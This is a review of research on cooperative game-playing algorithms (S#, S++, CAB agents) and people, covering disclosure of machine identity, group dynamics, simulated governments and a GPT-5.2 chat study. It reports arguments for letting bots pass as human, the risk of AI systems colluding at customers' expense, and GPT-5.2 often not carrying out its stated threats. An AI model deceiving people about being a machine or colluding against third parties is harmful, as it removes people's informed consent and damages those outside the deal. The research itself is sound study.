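Most of the people had noticed the better deal. Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed taking turns or agreed to it at some point, although only 12 made it their first proposal. Among the pairs that discussed taking turns, 23 of 28 went on to do it when the robot gave signals of either kind, compared with three of eight when it gave none. The robot caused some of these failures and the person caused others. One participant tried to carry out the deal while the robot kept trying to dominate. Two others proposed taking turns and then refused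 to let the robot have the squares when its turn came.

Over all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 a round and its human partners $0.61. Strategy signals made both sides richer without doing much about this gap:

| Tibor's strategy signals | Person, per round | Robot, per round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | $0.46 | $0.76 | $0.30 |
| On | $0.76 | $1.04 | $0.28 |

The robot often asked for more than an equal share. In 12 of the 22 games with strategy signals, it proposed always getting the squares itself. People made the same demand in four. A designer who judged S# only by its own earnings, or only by the rate of cooperation, would miss this imbalance.

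To check whether people fought with Tibor simply because it was a robot, Whiting and colleagues ran a control study in which 10 people played in silence against a person who secretly followed S#'s instructions. The results resembled those with the silent robot. These disguised games had significantly more fights than games between two ordinary people, and participants earned only about half as much. The drop in overall cooperation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.087). With only 10 participants, the study cannot rule out some effect of knowing the partner is a robot, but it suggests that S#'s strategy was the main cause.

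### Why the strategies clashed

The clash arises because S# inherits its filter from S++ and starts with a high aspiration level. In the Block Dilemma, S# therefore begins by trying to dominate or take turns, although its default first move can happen to produce the safe compromise. It starts considering that compromise only after plans with higher potential payoffs have failed for a while.

A made-up example with the point values above shows how long this can take. Suppose the aspiration level starts at 25, each round of fighting costs S# 5 points, and λ, which sets how slowly the level moves, is 0.95. After *n* rounds of fighting, the level is

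25 × 0.95^n − 5 × (1 − 0.95^n) = 30 × 0.95^n − 5

This is 18.2 after five rounds and 17.1 after six. The machine therefore does not consider the safe compromise, worth 18, until the two have fought for six of the 15 rounds. By then the human partner has good reason to think the machine is hostile.

This problem doesn't arise between two copies of S#, which both rule out the safe compromise and keep looking until they find a better deal, or between two silent people, who are both willing to settle for less. Whiting and colleagues expect similar trouble with other algorithms that maximize expected payoff, since people often give risk and fairness more weight than such algorithms do.

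One of the two remedies they discuss is to give the machine a detailed model of how people behave and have it choose the best strategy against that model. In the Block Dilemma, the machine would then accept the safe compromise when nobody can talk. But it might pass up better deals that people could have learned to accept. Accurate models of people are also very hard to build for situations the designer hasn't already studied.

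The other remedy is for the machine to keep proposing the richer deal, but in a way that makes the deal more attractive and less risky to people. The machine would have to weigh fairness and risk along with payoff when choosing what to propose. Whiting and colleagues did not build such a machine, and they tested only one game, one robot and one algorithm.

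## Identified machines, larger groups and the cooperative AI agenda

In the 2018 experiments with S#, people did not know whether they were playing a person or a program, and every game had two players. Crandall and his collaborators have also studied what happens when people know their partner is a machine, and when many players interact at once.

### When people know their partner is a machine

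In 2019 Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, including Crandall, published *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half played another participant and half played S++, which cannot send messages. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others. This let them separate the effect of the partner's actions from the effect of participants' beliefs about what the partner was.

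People cooperated with S++ in 46 per cent of rounds and with each other in 41 per cent. Those who believed their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less. The paper plots the four groups' rates as curves without giving an average for each. If the ten-point penalty was the same for both kinds of partner, the averages were roughly these:

| Actual partner | What participants believed | Participants | Estimated cooperation | Trend over 50 rounds |
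|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | Person | 160 | 51% | Steady |
| Person | Person | 170 | 46% | Falling |
| S++ | Bot | 188 | 41% | Steady |
| Person | Bot | 180 | 36% | Falling |

S++ therefore drew more cooperation than a person did only when its partners thought it was human. When they knew it was a machine, it and its partners cooperated less than two people who knew they were both human. The gap closed late in the game because cooperation between people declined.

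Belief about whether the partner was human made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far. In the researchers' statistical model of round 2, believing that the partner was human had about half the effect of having seen it cooperate in round 1.

The bias lasted through all 50 rounds, and the researchers found no significant sign that the gap narrowed with experience. S++'s own learning may have helped to sustain it. In this experiment, its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, and a lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

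To try to remedy this, the researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that data suggested people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These people behaved much like those who knew about the bot but got no advice. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with S++ tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

The experiment does not show whether people distrusted the bot or felt freer to exploit it. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues that supports the second explanation. In single-round games, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. If that was also the reason here, proof of the bot's good behaviour would not have helped much.

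### Should a machine disclose what it is?

This became a public question in 2018, when Google presented Duplex, an automated assistant that could book restaurant tables by phone while imitating human hesitations. Critics called it deceitful. The argument for letting machines pass as human is that people may get better results. *Human-Machine Interactions*, a release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the example of help desks, which might assist people faster if their bots could pose as humans.

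Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare such a policy to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because blind auditions make hiring fairer as well as more effective, while a disguised bot may gain efficiency but undermine people's dignity. Consent is also a problem. A bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues do not recommend deception and leave that decision to the people who would deal with the bots.

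The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted in Nature Middle East (2019), took a more protective view. He hopes for a "right to know" in most situations, and at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that contact with another person has benefits that are hard to quantify and easy for developers to overlook when they pursue efficiency.

The efficiency at stake depends on the setting, and later experiments have produced conflicting results. Anwar and Georgalos list three papers from 2025 in which cooperation fell when participants knew they faced an AI. In their own experiment, they found no such drop once people could talk. Participants who knew they were playing GPT-5.2, and could chat before every round, cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds, compared with 76 per cent for participants with a human partner. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051)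 and shrank to three percentage points in the last three games.

This shows that an openly artificial partner can do as well as a human one, but it does not isolate the effect of disclosure. GPT-5.2 was more cooperative than the average person, whereas the 2019 study varied what people believed about their partner separately from how the partner behaved. The two groups also played in different laboratories, and those with the AI had 120 seconds to chat instead of 40. Still, if conversation can make up for the cooperation lost through disclosure, there is less reason to disguise a machine.

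### From pairs to groups

When two people play, the one harmed by a breach can punish it. In a larger group, the victim may be too weak to retaliate, so someone else has to take a loss to punish the breach. Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024), including Crandall, introduced the Junior High Game in *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* to study such problems.

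Each player in this game tries to become popular. In every round, players divide their tokens between keeping them, giving them to others and attacking others. With the paper's settings, a token is worth 0.95 to a player who keeps it and 1.3 to a player who receives it as a gift. A token used to attack an undefended player gains the attacker 1.6, and the victim loses the same amount. The game multiplies each token's value by the popularity of the player who uses it, so popular players can help or harm others more.

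Suppose two equally popular players each put all their tokens into one action. If both give, each gets 1.3. If one attacks while the other gives, the attacker gets 1.6 + 1.3 = 2.9 and the giver loses 1.6. If both attack, their gains and losses cancel out. Giving and attacking thus form a prisoner's dilemma. Players can also defend themselves by keeping tokens, which blocks any attack weaker than the defence. Several attackers together can break through a defence that would stop each of them alone, so players have a reason to form alliances.

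The team's agent, CAB (short for Community-Aware Behavior), decides what to do in three steps:

1. It sorts the players into communities according to who has helped or harmed whom.
2. It chooses a community it would like to belong to. It weighs how cohesive and how strong the group would be, its own standing there, how much the members have given it and how well they reciprocate with one another.
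3. It keeps some tokens for defence, considers an attack and gives the rest to members of the chosen community.

Ninety numerical settings control these steps, 30 each for when the agent is poor, middling or rich. The researchers found values for them by simulating evolution over 200 generations, in which the most popular agents passed on their settings.

They then had 24 experienced players join games of eight that contained two, four or six CAB agents. The agents ended up nearly as popular as the people, and the difference was not statistically significant. People spent 8.4 per cent of their tokens on attacks, while the agents spent less than 0.1 per cent. Groups with more agents were more prosperous and more equal, as one would expect when fewer players attack. The agents also failed to defend their friends. In one game, when one person attacked another, the victim's human ally struck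 back but a CAB agent also allied with the victim did nothing.

Skaggs and colleagues tested this weakness by putting eight CAB agents in a game with two programs that coordinate to rob the weakest player. The table shows the average popularity of each side.

| How the CAB agents got their settings | CAB agents | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved without thieves | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved with thieves | 71.5 | 65.3 |
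| Written by hand to defend friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Written by hand, then evolved without thieves | 9.4 | 144.9 |
| Written by hand, then evolved with thieves | 19.6 | 125.1 |

CAB agents can defeat the thieves if enough of them retaliate when someone attacks a friend. This behaviour did not evolve on its own, and when the researchers added it by hand, evolution removed it. Agents that evolved among thieves from random settings instead learned to keep all their tokens, which protected them but ended trade. The researchers point out that evolution selected each agent for its own success. Fighting for a friend uses up tokens, while everyone benefits from a weaker thief, so an agent does best if others fight. In two-player games, by contrast, Crandall's algorithms could learn to cooperate while pursuing their own payoff.

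### Agents modelled on people

Skaggs and Crandall (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, fitted agents to records of human play. They compared two theories of human behaviour, one in which players return whatever others did to them in the last round and one in which players act on group membership, as CAB does. They fitted each theory in two ways, by searching for a single group of settings that best matched everybody and by evolving a varied population of 100 settings so that every recorded human game had at least one good match.

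The varied CAB population behaved most like human groups. Agents fitted to the average person gave away most of their tokens and rarely kept any or attacked, so their societies were richer and more equal than human ones. Agents that treated each player as that player had treated them in the previous round changed their behaviour more erratically than people do. A statistical test on eleven measures together found no significant difference between the varied CAB societies and human ones (p = 0.486), though the comparison included only 15 human games. The varied CAB agents still changed their allocations visibly less from round to round than people do.

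Eight experienced players then joined games with equal numbers of people and agents and tried to identify the bots. They were right in 127 of 224 judgements (56.7 per cent). Skaggs and Crandall put chance at 57.1 per cent, the score of a player who calls everyone a bot. Picking four of the seven other players at random would average 51 per cent, so people may have had a slight ability to spot the bots, but the sample is too small to tell.

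Unlike the evolved agents, these sometimes joined in punishment. When two people fought in one game, three of the four agents sided with the better-connected person, as did the other two people. This makes the agents realistic, but an agent that copies human alliances will also help strong players overpower weak ones.

In the BYU doctoral dissertation *Toward Understanding Multi-Agent Decision Making in Complex Societies*, Skaggs (2025) went on to study which strategies in the game survive evolution and which make a society productive. Skaggs concludes that higher-order reasoning and awareness of communities are critical for sustaining cooperation.

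Another solution is to have an institution do the punishing. Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) added governments to the Junior High Game in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, a paper Crandall co-wrote with two political scientists. A government is a player that follows fixed rules. It collects fees, punishes offences and redistributes tokens among the 20 members of the society, who are played by the agents modelled on people. The researchers used simulated evolution to find the best government for each of several aims.

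When everyone started with equal wealth, the governments that served members best held at most 3 per cent of society's wealth. When a fifth of the players were coordinated thieves, the best governments held between 27 and 30.5 per cent and used it to disable the thieves early. In a society with a wealth distribution like Britain's, a government that gave equal weight to wealth and equality cut the Gini index, a measure of inequality, from 0.59 to about 0.20. It also raised total wealth by 38 per cent compared with having no government.

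These governments were in power from the first round, so the results do not show that the members would have created them. Richards and colleagues also warn that very different models can produce the same outputs, and they use theirs to question theories rather than prove them.

### The cooperative AI agenda

Cooperative AI is a research programme on how people and machines can find and secure joint gains. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out its agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Crandall had already developed M-Qubed, S++ and S# by then, so any resemblance they bear to the agenda does not show that it influenced him. The 2024 paper by Skaggs and colleagues cites a 2021 article on cooperative AI by Dafoe and colleagues in a list of works on the board game Diplomacy.

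His work on communication fits the agenda most closely, since S# proposes deals, responds to proposals and discounts those of a partner that does not keep its word. S# uses a vocabulary that its designers wrote, and he does not examine in these studies how machines could develop a shared language of their own.

Understanding other agents includes working out what they want. S++ and S# are given their partner's payoffs from the start. M-Qubed is not, but it does not infer them and learns only which actions bring high rewards. The agents modelled on people in the Junior High Game predict behaviour well without explaining the preferences behind it. A machine that negotiates with a stranger would usually have to discover the stranger's preferences, which the stranger might have reasons to hide.

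Crandall relies almost entirely on repetition to make commitments credible. S#'s threats are credible because it can carry them out in later rounds, and its promises are credible because it would lose future cooperation by breaking them. His algorithms cannot bind themselves, for instance through an enforceable contract or by letting the partner inspect their code. They therefore offer little help in one-time encounters or when a single betrayal would do irreparable damage.

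Crandall's recent work on the Junior High Game studies institutions, but his interest in them began earlier. His curriculum vitae lists three master's theses on regulating societies of machines that he supervised at Masdar in 2013 and 2014. Researchers in cooperative AI now compare institutions for language models. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Emanuel Tewolde introduces CoopEval, a framework for testing which mechanisms sustain cooperation between AI agents. CoopEval compares the mechanisms around the players, whereas Crandall's two-player work mostly tries to improve the player under fixed rules.

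In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues add the concern of collusion, in which AI systems cooperate in ways that harm others. Crandall's measures of success in two-player games count only the players' payoffs, so two copies of S# that fixed prices at customers' expense would score as successful cooperators.

### From set phrases to free conversation

S# announces what its current plan will do, so its words and actions usually agree. A language model can word a promise in any way, but nothing in its design ensures that its next move will match. The chats that Anwar and Georgalos recorded show how well GPT-5.2's actions matched its words.

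When the players could chat before every round, those who offered to cooperate if their partner did kept their word 98 per cent of the time when the partner cooperated. But of 108 threats to punish a partner who then defected, players carried out only half. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this pattern to the participants, but their count includes both people and GPT-5.2. People made only about 14 threats in those games, so nearly all of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2. The model kept its promises about as well as S# does, but it often failed to carry out its threats.

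A first exchange of messages helped when people chatted with each other, as it had with S#'s set phrases, and the messages did not need to be elaborate. The median message was two words long and almost none stated a rule for later rounds, yet people cooperated in about three quarters of rounds.

People seem to have treated GPT-5.2 differently from a human partner. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of those who could chat with it every round cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those who had a human partner. With a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat. The estimates are uncertain because unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat look identical until someone defects. Fewer than one round in six came after a defection when people could chat with GPT-5.2, compared with more than a quarter when they had a human partner.

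Without chat, about 40 per cent of people defected throughout. The model usually opened with cooperation, but it was not defenceless because it retaliated, mostly in tit-for-tat fashion.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examined whether language models cooperate because it pays, using a game in which members of a group give up some of their own money to avert a shared loss. When there was no risk of loss, contributing could only lose a player money, yet some models still contributed. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of these contributions. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little when the risk was low and its fair share when the risk was high.

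S++ cooperates only when it calculates that doing so will increase its payoff. A model that always cooperates may look just as capable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a willing partner. Crandall's comparison of 25 algorithms across 144 kinds of game is a better test, because it includes games in which always cooperating would be a mistake.
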